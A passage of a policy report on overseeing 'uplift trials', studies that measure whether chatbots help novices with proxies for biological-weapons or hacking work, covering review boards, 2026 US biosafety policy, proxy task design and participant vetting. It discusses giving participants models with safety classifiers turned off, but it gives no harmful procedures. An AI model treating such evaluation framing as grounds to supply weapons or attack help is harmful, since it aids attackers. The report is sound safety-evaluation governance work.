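An institution's officials may block a study that the IRB has approved, although they may not approve one that the IRB has rejected. The Common Rule allows them to ask about misuse but doesn't require anyone to do so.

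### When a company needs no IRB

Federal law usually doesn't require a company to get approval from an institutional review board (IRB) for an uplift trial it runs without federal money or staff, as long as the trial doesn't test a product that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. Facebook didn't need approval for the same reason when it altered users' news feeds to study their moods. State law may be stricter. Maryland applies the federal requirements to all research on people in the state, regardless of who funds it. A university partner may also require review under its own policy, and many journals won't publish research on people without it.

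Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend formal review even where the law does not require it. They argue that if governments and companies will rely on these experiments, outsiders need reason to trust how the research team treated its participants.

A more practical reason is that it can be hard to refuse an employer's request. All ten volunteers in the Los Alamos pilot worked for the laboratory that ran it, and the hackers in Meta's early study were Meta employees. A manager who wants the study to go ahead is not the best person to judge whether staff feel free to say no. Novices also can't easily judge the hazards of a laboratory bench they have never used.

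Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that designing the task, obtaining approval and running the experiment could take weeks to months altogether. That much time seems reasonable for a trial that puts strangers in a laboratory. A company doesn't need its own committee, because it can pay an outside one. Even for research under the Common Rule, an institution may rely on an IRB that it does not operate, if the two document who is responsible for what.

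Voluntary review also lets a company ask the IRB to examine misuse as well, because the clause on long-range effects restricts IRBs only in studies governed by federal rules. The committee would need members who understand misuse, and a company hoping for quick approval might prefer not to ask.

### What a biosafety committee adds

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, sets the rules for IBCs. The *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* cover genetic material recombined or made in a laboratory, along with the cells, organisms and viruses that contain it. An IBC looks at the organism and the inserted genes, decides what containment the work needs, and checks the facilities, procedures and training. At least two members must come from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community.

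An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) covers some of the risks that an institutional review board (IRB) leaves out. It considers risks to technicians, neighbors and other members of the public, because a spill or an infection could reach them.

An institution that receives NIH money for this kind of research must apply the NIH Guidelines to all such work, including projects with other funding. The guidelines generally do not bind a private laboratory with no NIH money, but local law can require it to follow them. A 1977 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Active Site held its trial, requires this of anyone doing such research in the city.

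For a well-designed uplift trial, an IBC's review should be uneventful. The guidelines exempt much routine work with harmless laboratory bacteria, and a strain that glows does not need elaborate containment. But the committee assesses only the biological materials, not whether a chatbot has changed what the person handling them can do, which is the possibility uplift trials are run to test. Trials of planning or hacking involve no biological materials, so no IBC would review them.

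In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses by October 19 to a draft biosafety policy that would replace its current guidelines. The new policy would cover all biohazards, strengthen institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) and remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research. Because a careful uplift trial deliberately uses low-risk materials, it might receive less biosafety review under the new policy than it does now.

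### Dual-use policy after the 2025 order

Dual-use policy seems suited to uplift trials because it concerns the misuse of research. It has changed more than once in the past three years. In 2024 the U.S. Government issued a policy, building on earlier ones from 2012, 2014 and 2017, that covered research of concern on dangerous pathogens and toxins, and work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety practitioners interpreted and assessed this policy, note that the government quickly rescinded it.

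On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that called for an end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The order also called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than fourteen months.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, has replaced the 2024 policy. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for certain research in or involving countries and entities of concern. Work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research can still get federal money, but only after extra checks, including review by a single independent body for the whole government.

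The new system is not fully running. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to publish guidance. Counted from July 20, the deadlines are October 18 and November 17, 2026. Projects that NIH has already flagged as potentially dangerous gain-of-function research stay paused until NIH's own requirements are ready.

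Institutions with federal life-sciences funding must now check all their life-sciences research against the new policy's categories, appoint a responsible official, train researchers every year and monitor some research that has no federal funding, according to a law-firm analysis, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Penalties include up to five years of ineligibility for funding. The old approach relied mainly on lists of pathogens, but the new one can apply to any biological agent if the research could produce a specified dangerous outcome.

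The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* reproduces the policy's definition of life-sciences research, which includes any study or use of living organisms or viruses. A laboratory uplift trial at a federally funded university would therefore need checking. It would almost certainly pass, because making harmless bacteria glow does not make any biological agent more dangerous. The policy covers the risk that research could produce a more dangerous organism, but not the risk that an uplift trial could make a participant more dangerous.

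The older policies came a little closer to covering such trials. They defined dual-use research of concern partly by the knowledge it might provide, and that definition could in principle include a report on how novices learn laboratory work. But they applied it only to listed pathogens and toxins, so they also excluded a trial with harmless materials.

The new policy applies even less to studies done at a computer. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the policy's statement that purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". This exemption covers even software that designs new biological agents, although the policy applies once someone plans to make a dangerous design in a laboratory. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where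 AI meets biology. This monitoring could eventually lead to rules for uplift trials, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for approving the trials.

Privately funded trials face even less oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no overarching federal law governs laboratory biosafety and biosecurity. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls certain pathogens and toxins regardless of who funds the work, but no responsible uplift trial would give those to novices.

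### Britain and the European Union

British and EU biosafety law depends less on who pays for laboratory work. In Great Britain, the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 require anyone who works with genetically modified organisms in a laboratory to assess the risks to people and the environment, take advice from a genetic modification safety committee and notify the regulator before first using the premises. EU Directive 2009/41/EC requires member states to impose similar duties of assessment and notification. A private company that repeated the Active Site trial in London or Paris would therefore face binding biosafety rules even if it took no public money.

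Ethical review to protect participants is less consistent. British law requires an ethics committee to review drug trials and some other health research, but no general statute requires review when a company pays healthy adults to do laboratory tasks or attack practice computers. Universities and public funders usually require review as a condition of their support, so a privately funded trial run outside a university may need no ethical review, much as in the United States.

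Funders ask about misuse more directly. Applicants for EU research money must assess whether others could misuse their results, and the European Commission can attach conditions to a grant. In Britain, the Medical Research Council, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council and the charity Wellcome ask applicants to consider misuse under a joint policy. These questions are close to the ones that IRBs should leave aside under the Common Rule. Because the questions come from funders, a company that funds its own trial doesn't have to answer them.

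### How Active Site filled the gaps

Hong and colleagues list no federal grants for their laboratory trial at Active Site. The money came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, and from two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Common Rule therefore probably did not require an institutional review board, but the trial had one anyway, along with an institutional biosafety committee and an advisory board.

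The IRB, a company called Advarra that reviews research for a fee, approved the protocol and every later amendment. Some amendments came quickly. On the second day, for example, after few participants had passed the pipetting test, Hong and colleagues introduced a lower standard that allowed people to move on to other tasks.

The models also changed during the trial. In August the AI arm gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, again with the safety classifiers off. A new chatbot makes little difference to the participants' safety, but a more capable model without safety classifiers might be the trial's most important change for everyone else. A committee that follows the Common Rule's criteria has little reason to consider it closely.

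Hong and colleagues thank two members of the institutional biosafety committee by name. The committee would naturally have focused on the laboratory, which operated at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four. The human cells had tested negative for human pathogens, and the bacteria and the virus belonged to the lowest risk group.

The advisory board advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorized publication, all of which fall outside both committees' ordinary remit. Hong and colleagues name ten members and describe the board as experts in biosecurity, virology and national security.

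The table compares these roles, using the usual remit of an IRB and an IBC and Hong and colleagues' description of the board.

| Risk | Advarra (IRB) | IBC | Advisory board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants suffer injury, pressure or loss of privacy | Yes | Only hazards from the biological work | Could advise on design |
| Staff or bystanders come into contact with the materials | Not an approval criterion | Yes | Could advise on design |
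| A participant later misuses a skill | No clear duty | No | Could advise on design |
| Published results help an attacker | Outside its responsibility under the long-range clause | No | Yes, with authority over publication |

Oversight was weak for the risk in the third row, because no body had a definite duty to approve or reject the trial on that ground. Hong and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing biologically unconnected tasks, and the board may well have discussed it. But the authority they describe concerned publication, which came after 153 people had already practiced for weeks.

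Two of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the trial's design or implementation, but this statement does not cover publication, which is where the board had authority. The Frontier Model Forum's founders include all three companies whose models the trial tested, so a body close to those companies had a say in whether the results were published.

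This doesn't show that anything improper happened. Two members out of ten can't outvote the rest, and people from the industry may know better than anyone what a published transcript would reveal. The result was also fairly reassuring about AI, so the companies had no obvious reason to hold it back. A trial that found a large effect would be a harder test, because its paper would be more useful to an attacker and more embarrassing to a developer. A representative who objected to publishing it for commercial reasons could make the same arguments as someone concerned about public safety.

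Under the Common Rule, an IRB member with a conflicting interest can give information but cannot take part in the decision. Active Site could have applied the same rule to its funders' representatives, drawing on their expertise without letting them help authorize publication.

### Should there be a dedicated review body?

The Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) calls for replacing the current assortment of federal rules with a unified, fully independent system to govern the safety and security of biological research. The review body in the 2026 policy is a smaller step toward centralized oversight. Neither is designed for uplift trials, and the 2026 body would have no reason to review one that used harmless materials.

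A dedicated panel could ask the missing questions before a trial recruits anyone: whether the proxy task is closer to real weapons work than it needs to be, whether the study needs a model with its filters off, and what will happen if the result is alarming. Active Site had to assemble its own advisers to discuss such questions, and other research groups may not do so. A standing panel would also learn from one trial to the next, because it could see near misses and unpublished results that no single team would know about. It could also protect the interests of people outside the study, who have no representative on most of the existing committees.

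The panel would need to be independent of both the research team and the developer. Even a conscientious team has usually spent months on a trial by the time it asks for approval, and badly wants to get it.

The added danger from a trial with a good proxy task is probably very small. A review panel could easily do more harm by delaying evidence than it prevents by catching a bad design. GovAI's essay on the Active Site trial recommended new trials about every six months, and a three-month review would take half of that interval. Reviewers also have a reason to be too cautious, because they would be blamed for a trial that went wrong but not for a dangerous model that went on sale because a trial came too late.

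The panel's rules could also discourage companies from publishing their trials. If the rules applied only to research meant for publication, a company could avoid them by calling its study an internal product test and publishing nothing. The public would lose the results, and the participants would be no safer.

Dangerous pathogen research gives another reason for doubt. A 2017 federal policy provided for a health department panel to review the riskiest experiments before they received funding, but the panel could review only those referred to it. According to Reason (2025), a magazine sympathetic to critics of that system, the panel reviewed only a handful and never saw the coronavirus experiments in Wuhan that it should have vetted.

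Unclear definitions would cause the same trouble. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria for identifying dangerous gain-of-function research. An uplift panel would need similar criteria. "Any trial that might help an attacker" would be too broad, because it could cover an ordinary study of chatbots in a chemistry class.

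On balance, there is a good case for a panel with a narrow scope. It could review only trials that give novices a model with its safety classifier off and also have them practice tasks chosen to resemble weapons work or real cyberattacks. Few trials do both, so a small group of experts could promise an answer within a month and work at the same time as the IRB. Most planning studies and nearly all research on AI in education would not need the panel's review.

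Such a panel might not need a new law. Outside researchers need the developer's help to switch off the filters on a commercial chatbot, and developers could agree to give that access only to trials that an independent panel had approved. The arrangement would not cover a company's tests of its own models unless the company submitted those too, or models that anyone can download and modify. It would also give developers an excuse to refuse access to researchers they didn't like, so the panel would need to publish how many approved requests the companies turned down.

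## How can a dangerous skill be tested with harmless tasks?

No review committee has a clear duty to consider what participants might later do with their new skills, so much of the protection against misuse comes from the choice of task. A proxy task has to resemble dangerous work closely enough to be informative, but not so closely that participants get hurt or learn how to make a weapon. Researchers mainly do this by using harmless materials, avoiding tasks that a likely mistake could make hazardous, and splitting the work into parts that don't combine into anything usable.

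### Taking the danger out

Biologists sort organisms into four risk groups. Organisms in Risk Group 1 are not known to make healthy adults ill, while those in Risk Group 4 cause serious or fatal diseases that doctors usually cannot prevent or treat. The trial by Hong and colleagues used bacteria and a virus from Risk Group 1, but the human cells were in Risk Group 2 because even tested cells can carry infections that nobody looked for.

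A safer organism may also be easier to work with. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that its chosen virus cannot replicate by itself, which makes it safer to study, but is also generally considered simpler to make than influenza. A novice who produced it would therefore not have shown that they could produce something more dangerous.

Romero-Severson and colleagues rule out any task that a likely mistake could make hazardous, but mistakes are hard to predict because novices will find many ways to do the work besides the one in the written instructions. Hong and colleagues let participants choose their own materials, so the safety check had to cover every item on the shelves. Each extra item made the task more realistic but added possible mistakes for the researchers to consider.

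Hong and colleagues also made their tasks "chemically and biologically discontinuous". Participants received ready-made DNA for the virus task instead of using what they had built in the DNA task. In the last task, they measured a genetic molecule unrelated to the virus. Someone who passed all five tasks would have practiced many of the techniques for making a virus without taking one project from start to finish. The tasks weren't completely separate, though, because participants had to succeed at keeping human cells alive before they could attempt the virus task.

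OpenAI relied on separation even more in its study of GPT-4, because the questions concerned real biological threats and the hazard was in the written answers, which harmless materials could not make safe. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, designed five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and based each on a different agent and process. Even a participant who answered all five perfectly could not have combined the answers into a plan for any particular weapon. OpenAI did not publish the list of tasks.

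Separating tasks is a good way to avoid giving anyone a complete recipe, but it does much less to prevent people from learning general skills. Someone who learns to keep one kind of cell alive can probably do the same with another, and someone who learns to question a chatbot about one organism can ask it about a different one.

### Five criteria that conflict

Romero-Severson and colleagues used their ten-person pilot at Los Alamos to work out what makes a good task. They want it to be, in order of importance, safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective. A *resolving* task is one that almost nobody can complete without AI. A *representative* task resembles what an attacker would do under a stated threat model (who the attacker is, what they want and what resources they have). In a *segmented* task, people who fail one part can still attempt the next. An *objective* task's outcome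 depends as little as possible on an observer's opinion.

The worst conflict is between keeping the tasks safe and making them representative of a real attack. Dangerous organisms are hard to work with partly because an attacker has to avoid infecting himself and may not get a second chance. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, let participants attempt each task as many times as they liked within the eight weeks. Researchers could restore some of the difficulty by making participants handle harmless bacteria as if they were deadly, but the trial would then teach a skill that an attacker needs.

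Putting safety first does not fully resolve this conflict, because Romero-Severson and colleagues define a safe task as one that is safe for everyone involved, including participants and observers. Their definition doesn't cover what a participant might do a year later. If two tasks carry the same risk of an accident, researchers following the ranking would choose the one closer to weapons work because it is more representative, much as they would under the Common Rule. To protect outsiders, the definition of "safe" would also need to include the risk of later misuse.

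It is also hard to find a task of the right difficulty. The Los Alamos task was too easy: on the first attempt, four of the five people in the control arm and all five in the AI arm passed the first day, and everyone who reached the third day passed that too. (Staff helped people who got stuck, so the task may be harder than it looked.)

Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem, because most participants in both arms failed the tasks. When they planned the trial, they assumed that 58.5% of the control arm would pass the DNA task and 42% the virus task. According to Active Site, only 18% and 12% did. These lower rates fit the Los Alamos definition better, since few people could do the tasks without AI. But only 16% of the AI arm passed the DNA task and 18% the virus task. With nearly everyone failing in both arms, the tasks were about as uninformative as ones that nearly everyone passes.

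A resolving task should be too hard for most of the control arm but within reach of the AI arm if the AI helps. Researchers can test the first condition in a pilot without AI, but they can only guess at the second, because the trial is meant to measure how much the AI helps.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest taking a representative task and adding obstacles that people without AI would find hard to diagnose, such as a time limit, missing ingredients or mislabelled samples, rather than searching for an ideal task. This could bias the trial, because researchers who choose obstacles that a chatbot is good at overcoming will find that the chatbot helps. It is also strange to give novices mislabelled samples in a study that puts safety first. A time limit seems the least bad option, since it applies equally to both arms and adds no new material, although a real attacker may have no deadline.

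Segmentation would have helped the Los Alamos pilot. Its three days ran in sequence, so on the first attempt only four of the ten volunteers reached the last day. All four passed, either because the last day was easy or because only the most capable people got that far. In a segmented trial, researchers would give everyone a working sample at the start of each day, including those who had failed the day before. Segmentation also helps with safety, because it is easier to keep separate parts from forming a usable whole. But the researchers would be giving volunteers samples that an attacker would have to make themselves.

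OpenAI's graders did almost the reverse, giving no accuracy points for advanced steps if a participant left out an earlier step they depended on, because the omission would have stopped a real attempt. This scoring is better than segmentation for estimating how often a whole procedure would work, but worse for finding out where AI helps.

Objectivity causes the least trouble. A machine's count of living cells is better evidence than an observer's note that the cells looked healthy. But somebody still has to choose the pass mark. After the sessions had ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the mark for the virus task to a fifth of the original because they had supplied too little material for the original to be realistic. They did this before they knew which participants were in which arm, so the comparison between the arms remained fair. But they matched the new mark to what their own staff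 could achieve, whereas Romero-Severson and colleagues would derive it from the threat model. An attacker who wants to frighten people might need only a trace, while another might need a certain amount, so the same sample could be a success for one and a failure for the other.

### Practice networks in place of real targets

Researchers who study hacking can apply the same safety principles by building a practice network. They set up their own computers, fill them with invented data, add weaknesses that security specialists already know about, and cut the network off from everyone else's systems. The hackers in the RAND and Meta studies described earlier attacked some kind of practice target.

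Invented data serves the same purpose as harmless bacteria, because nobody loses anything when a participant steals it. Isolating the test systems protects other people's computers from likely mistakes, such as mistyping an address or releasing a program that copies itself. Using old weaknesses that software companies have already fixed also makes participants less likely to leave with a method that works on up-to-date systems.

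Hacking trials can get much closer to the real task than biology trials can without risking an accident. A practice network can run the same software as a hospital, whereas a harmless bacterium is a different organism from the dangerous one it replaces. The danger is that participants can use the same commands from home after the trial, without a laboratory or any controlled material. Practice networks also leave out some of what makes real attacks hard, including defenders who notice an intruder and the fear of getting caught.

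Complete isolation is difficult in an uplift trial because both arms need the internet, and the AI arm usually needs a model that runs on a company's servers. Researchers have to give participants separate connections to the internet and to the target, with no route between them. If the AI can run commands itself, researchers have to prevent both the AI and the participant from linking the two connections.

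### What the proxy must share with the real task

Even if many people in the AI arm pass a proxy task, they may be unable to do the dangerous task if it requires something the proxy left out. If everyone fails, some may still be able to do the dangerous task if the proxy was harder in an important way.

An easier version of the real task can therefore give good evidence of safety when people fail it, but only weak evidence of danger when they pass. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, applies similar reasoning to benchmarks, since a poor score on a very easy test may rule out a dangerous ability. Under the standard, developers should say which kind of attacker and which ability a test concerns, and which scores would count as evidence that the ability is present or absent. For full credit, they must also say whether they chose those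 scores before running the test. The standard is mainly for benchmarks, but uplift trials need to report the same details.

A ready-made laboratory and a simplified DNA task made Hong and colleagues' trial easier than a real attempt in some ways, but the lack of outside help and extra time made it harder in others. The low success rate is therefore reassuring but not conclusive. Hong and colleagues also point out that the few participants who passed did not show that they could build a laboratory or complete a whole project.

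Uplift is harder to extrapolate from a harmless task to the real one than success is, because it depends on how much AI helps with the steps the harmless task leaves out. In the invented trial with glowing bacteria, 30% of the AI arm and 20% of the control arm passed, a risk ratio of 1.5. In this example, the real task also requires people to obtain a laboratory and materials, which one person in ten could do, regardless of laboratory skill.

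| Effect of AI on the missing step | AI arm completes everything | Control arm completes everything | Risk ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None: 10% succeed in both arms | 3% | 2% | 1.5 |
| AI doubles success, from 10% to 20% | 6% | 2% | 3 |
| Nobody succeeds in either arm | 0% | 0% | Undefined |

If AI makes no difference to the missing step, the risk ratio stays the same but the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to one. If AI helps with that step, the proxy understates the uplift. If nobody can do the missing step, AI provides no uplift on the real task, however much it helped with the proxy. Readers can't tell which case applies if a trial reports only the proxy result.

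The table is based on the assumption that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next, which was clearly untrue in Hong and colleagues' trial. If success at the DNA and virus tasks had been unrelated, about 2% of the control arm would have passed both (18% × 12%). In fact, 6.6% passed both and the cell task as well. The same few people tended to succeed at everything, so multiplying the average success rates for separate tasks would understate how often someone completes the whole set.

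Combining the tasks into one project could also make them harder. A sample that passes a test may not be good enough for the next step, and someone who has mastered each technique may still plan the project badly. AI might help a lot with planning, or its small errors might build up over several weeks. Researchers cannot measure either effect if they keep the tasks separate for safety.

Another limitation is that a trial usually tests one method, while an attacker can choose whichever method AI helps with most, including one that nobody tested. METR (2026) acknowledges in an essay that the Active Site trial directly addressed only one threat model, but argues in a footnote that the result is informative about many others, because models that do well on one kind of benchmark often do well on the rest. That is some evidence, but a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a model will help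 people with the work. Hong and colleagues chose models partly for their performance on a DNA assembly benchmark, yet participants in the AI arm were no more likely than those in the control arm to complete the DNA task.

### Can anyone check a proxy?

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how well proxies work instead of relying on judgment. Experts would rate each task on a set of features (18 in the paper's example), such as its complexity and how much chemistry it requires, and a formula would convert the ratings for any two tasks into a similarity score. Researchers would then measure uplift on many proxies and on the tasks they stand in for, and estimate how similar two tasks must be before uplift on one predicts uplift on the other.

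Checking whether a proxy predicts uplift on dangerous tasks would require measuring uplift on those tasks, which proxies are meant to avoid. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that are similar to the proxy but distinct from it, which could all be harmless. This would be worth doing, because if uplift at making bacteria glow doesn't even predict uplift at making them produce insulin, nobody should use it to predict uplift on dangerous tasks. If it does, predicting uplift on dangerous tasks would still be an extrapolation, but a better supported one.

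The numbers in the proposal are only illustrative. For a similarity score *S*, the example gives the probability that a proxy is valid as 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59*S*)). A score of 0.78 gives 88%, which sounds impressive until one notices that a score of zero gives 68%. The suggested standard for a valid proxy is also low. It requires a correlation of at least 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the real task, and at that level the proxy would account for only about 6% of the variation in the real result. (Elsewhere in the paper the requirement is 25%, which is much stricter.)

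### Do proxies tell us anything about real attackers?

A critic could argue that better proxies would not help much because the participants are so unlike real attackers. Hong and colleagues' participants were mostly undergraduates paid by the hour. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, included trained scientists, and the FBI concluded that an American biodefense researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. People like these may have years to prepare and colleagues to help them. OpenAI also suspected that attackers are usually held back more by a lack of laboratory access and relevant expertise than by a lack of information. If so, a written test does not measure the main obstacles, and a trial that provides a laboratory removes one of them.

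This objection is partly about who participates, and researchers could address that by giving harmless tasks to trained biologists. But METR points out that success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Experts would also need more advanced tasks, which are harder to keep separate from dangerous work.

People have to judge the risk somehow, and a proxy task in a real laboratory is closer to the real task than a benchmark is. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters, who greatly overestimated how many novices would finish the core tasks, even without AI. METR reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The result corrected their mistaken view of how hard laboratory work is for beginners, which no benchmark would have done, though their change of mind doesn't prove that the proxy was a good one.

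METR also says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world. This is a serious problem when using a single result to estimate the chance of an attack, but it matters less if researchers repeat the same task with newer models. The proxy leaves out the same steps each time, so a jump in uplift from 2 to 15 percentage points would be a warning even if neither figure were accurate for real attackers. Repeated trials could still miss the danger if new models improved mainly at the omitted steps, such as planning a whole project, so researchers would occasionally need to test those steps separately.

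## How are the participants and the model supervised?

Harmless tasks limit what participants practice, but researchers must still decide who may take part and how freely the model may answer them. OpenAI and Hong et al. describe their arrangements in the most detail. OpenAI checked its 100 participants for criminal records and bound them to secrecy, while Hong et al. advertised to the public and relied mainly on controls in the laboratory.

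### Who gets in

Hong and colleagues recruited participants around Boston through advertisements at universities, on social media and recruitment platforms, and at community events. Applicants had to be adults, new to laboratory work, free for the whole eight weeks, and able to follow written safety instructions in English. They excluded anyone who couldn't complete the safety training, refused random assignment, or refused to follow the rules. The published criteria do not include a criminal background check.

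OpenAI's participants all passed a security screening. They also had to be US citizens or permanent residents, sign a non-disclosure agreement and complete confidentiality training. Citizenship is nearly useless for judging who is dangerous, but the rule may exist because US export law can treat showing sensitive technical information to a foreign national as an export.

OpenAI had more reason to be strict, because its participants researched real biological threats while Hong and colleagues' participants grew harmless organisms. But with the safety classifiers off, someone in the AI arm of the laboratory trial could have asked about something much more dangerous than the assigned tasks.

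A background check finds only people whom the police have already caught, so it removes only some of the danger. As an invented example, suppose one adult in 100,000 would misuse what a trial taught, and a check would catch a third of them. In a trial with 150 randomly chosen adults, the check would cut the chance of enrolling such a person from about 0.15% to 0.10%. Such people could be more common among applicants than in the general population, because someone who wants the skills has a reason to apply. Confirming each applicant's identity and asking why they want to take part would address that problem more directly than searching court records.

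Vetting also makes the participants less like the attackers researchers want to learn about. It is meant to exclude aspiring terrorists, so a sample of law-abiding residents willing to sign a secrecy agreement will contain few of them. Such a sample could easily give the wrong success rate for attackers, but it gives the wrong uplift only if vetted people gain more or less from AI than attackers would.

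Hong and colleagues have a little evidence on this. In their control arm, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. But AI's effect on that task did not clearly vary with reasoning, biology experience or earlier use of chatbots. These comparisons are weak, because the trial had difficulty detecting any overall effect of AI and so had little chance of detecting differences in that effect between subgroups. Still, they give no reason to think that a clean criminal record distorts the estimate much.

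Other features of recruitment probably distort it more. OpenAI's students had a median age of 25 and were more educated and experienced than the company had expected, and it declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general from them. Some of the novices whom Zhang and colleagues recruited had experience in evaluating language models or writing prompts for them, so they may have got more out of the models than an ordinary beginner would. Recruiters also can't give participants an attacker's determination; for example, Hong and colleagues' afternoon group went home at five o'clock.

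If researchers vet participants, they should vet everyone before random assignment. Vetting only the people assigned to use an unrestricted model would make the arms no longer comparable, because the control arm could still include people who would have failed. When everyone is vetted first, the comparison stays fair, but the results describe only the kind of people who pass.

OpenAI also tried to recruit as few people as the research allowed, because each repeat of its study, and each similar study by another developer, would expose a new group to information about biological threats. Participants in the control arm are exposed too, because they research the same threats with a search engine. Inviting the same people back would reduce the number exposed, but they would no longer be new to the subject.

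### What should participants agree to?

Hong and colleagues obtained written consent before any study procedures began. Their recruitment and consent materials emphasized that participation was voluntary and anyone who declined or withdrew would face no penalty and would keep their pay for time already spent. Any study should promise this, but an uplift trial also needs to tell people some things that an ordinary consent form doesn't need to include.

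Before participants sign a consent form, they should know that the trial measures whether AI helps people with techniques that others could misuse. Some people would gladly learn to grow cells but would not want to contribute to research on weapons, whatever its purpose, and they can't make that choice if the form describes a study of AI in science education. The form needn't name the particular attack that the tasks stand in for. Researchers might prefer to be vague, since an advertisement that mentions biological weapons could attract the wrong applicants, and people who know the hypothesis may behave differently. They can address the first worry by leaving weapons out of the advertisement. Vagueness does less to address the second, because participants can see whether they have a chatbot, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that expectations could bias their results for that reason.

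Participants should also know how the trial may affect them after it ends. The skills they learn transfer to other work, mostly for the good, but they might one day have to explain those skills to a suspicious official. If the model has had protections removed, it may also give answers they would rather not have read. Participants who withdraw can stop attending, and perhaps have their records deleted, but they can't undo what they have already learned or read.

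Hong and colleagues kept chat logs and search histories, stored participants' lab notebooks online, and used commercial monitoring software that tracked which applications and documents people used and for how long. Each participant had a random code for submitting data and an alliterative pseudonym, such as "Wise Wolf", for daily use. The researchers used the codes mainly to keep assessors from learning who was in which arm. The codes also protect privacy, but only partly, because over 156 hours people are likely to type something that identifies them.

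A consent form should say who will read the chats, how long the researchers will keep them, and whether the company that runs the model gets a copy. In a planning study, even a promise not to pass on names may not be enough, because participants who follow the instructions leave a record of asking how to make a weapon, which could ruin them if someone read it out of context.

The researchers must also decide what to do if a chat suggests that a participant intends harm. They can't promise complete confidentiality and then call the police. But a consent form that warns of police reports may make honest participants hesitate to ask questions the trial depends on, and the results from the AI arm would then understate what the model can do. The best compromise is probably to define the exception to confidentiality narrowly. Questions within the assigned task would never count against anyone,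 but a credible threat, or repeated requests for dangerous help unrelated to the task, would go to a named person outside the research team.

The duty of confidentiality lasts longest. OpenAI told its participants not to discuss the content of the evaluation, post information online or save anything they produced. In training, it stressed that their work could help an adversary even if every fact came from public sources. An agreement like this is good at preventing careless disclosure, but it will not stop someone who enrolled in bad faith.

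The duty of confidentiality should have limits. A participant who cuts a hand, or thinks the supervisors are ignoring a hazard, must be free to tell a doctor, a regulator or the review board. Where the Common Rule applies, a consent form may not make people waive their legal rights. The duty should also cover only what is dangerous. If a biology student spends a summer on harmless tasks such as growing cells, there is no good reason to stop the student from listing that work on a résumé.

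### Safety training and observation

Hong and colleagues' participants took safety training online and in person before starting. The Los Alamos volunteers completed all the training required of anyone in that laboratory. OpenAI's participants did no laboratory work, so their safety training was about information. It explained what dual-use research is, with examples from drug development and language models, and covered the seven kinds of experiment that US policy then singled out as most worrying. Covering those experiments carries a small attention hazard, though the list was already public.

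Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend observing participants at all times, both for safety and because the observations are data. At Los Alamos, they also kept the volunteers apart so they couldn't copy each other. Active Site says that trained safety officers watched participants in the larger trial continuously while they worked.

A safety officer who knows biology will often see a participant about to make a mistake that will waste a week. A rule of intervening only when someone is in danger is hard to apply, because the same habits often protect both the participant and the experiment. For example, keeping a workspace sterile keeps microbes out of the cells and keeps whatever is in the cells off the worker, so an officer who corrects this habit for safety also teaches the participant technique. This does little harm if both arms get the same amount of correction, but an officer can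 see who has a chatbot open and may, without meaning to, step in more often for the people who don't. Researchers should log every intervention and report the totals for each arm.

### What payment encourages

Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. At a hypothetical $20 an hour, 156 hours would pay $3,120, about what a student might earn from a summer job. Pay on that scale could lead someone to ignore doubts about the safety of the work or the purpose of the research. Very low pay would also be a problem, because it would restrict the trial to people who can afford eight weeks of nearly unpaid work.

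The trial's materials promised that participants who withdrew would still be paid for the time they had already spent. A completion bonus weakens that promise somewhat. A participant who becomes uneasy in week seven has a financial reason to stay until the end of week eight, and a bigger bonus makes that reason stronger. Researchers could avoid this by paying the bonus in weekly installments.

Zhang and colleagues chose not to reward performance. Most of the people who did their written tasks were staff working in person for an hourly wage, and the researchers argue that these staff had little or no reason to cheat. This is persuasive, but the staff also had little reason to try hard, whereas an attacker cares a great deal about succeeding. If participants in the AI arm make little effort because a mediocre answer pays the same as a good one, the trial may miss part of what the model makes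 possible.

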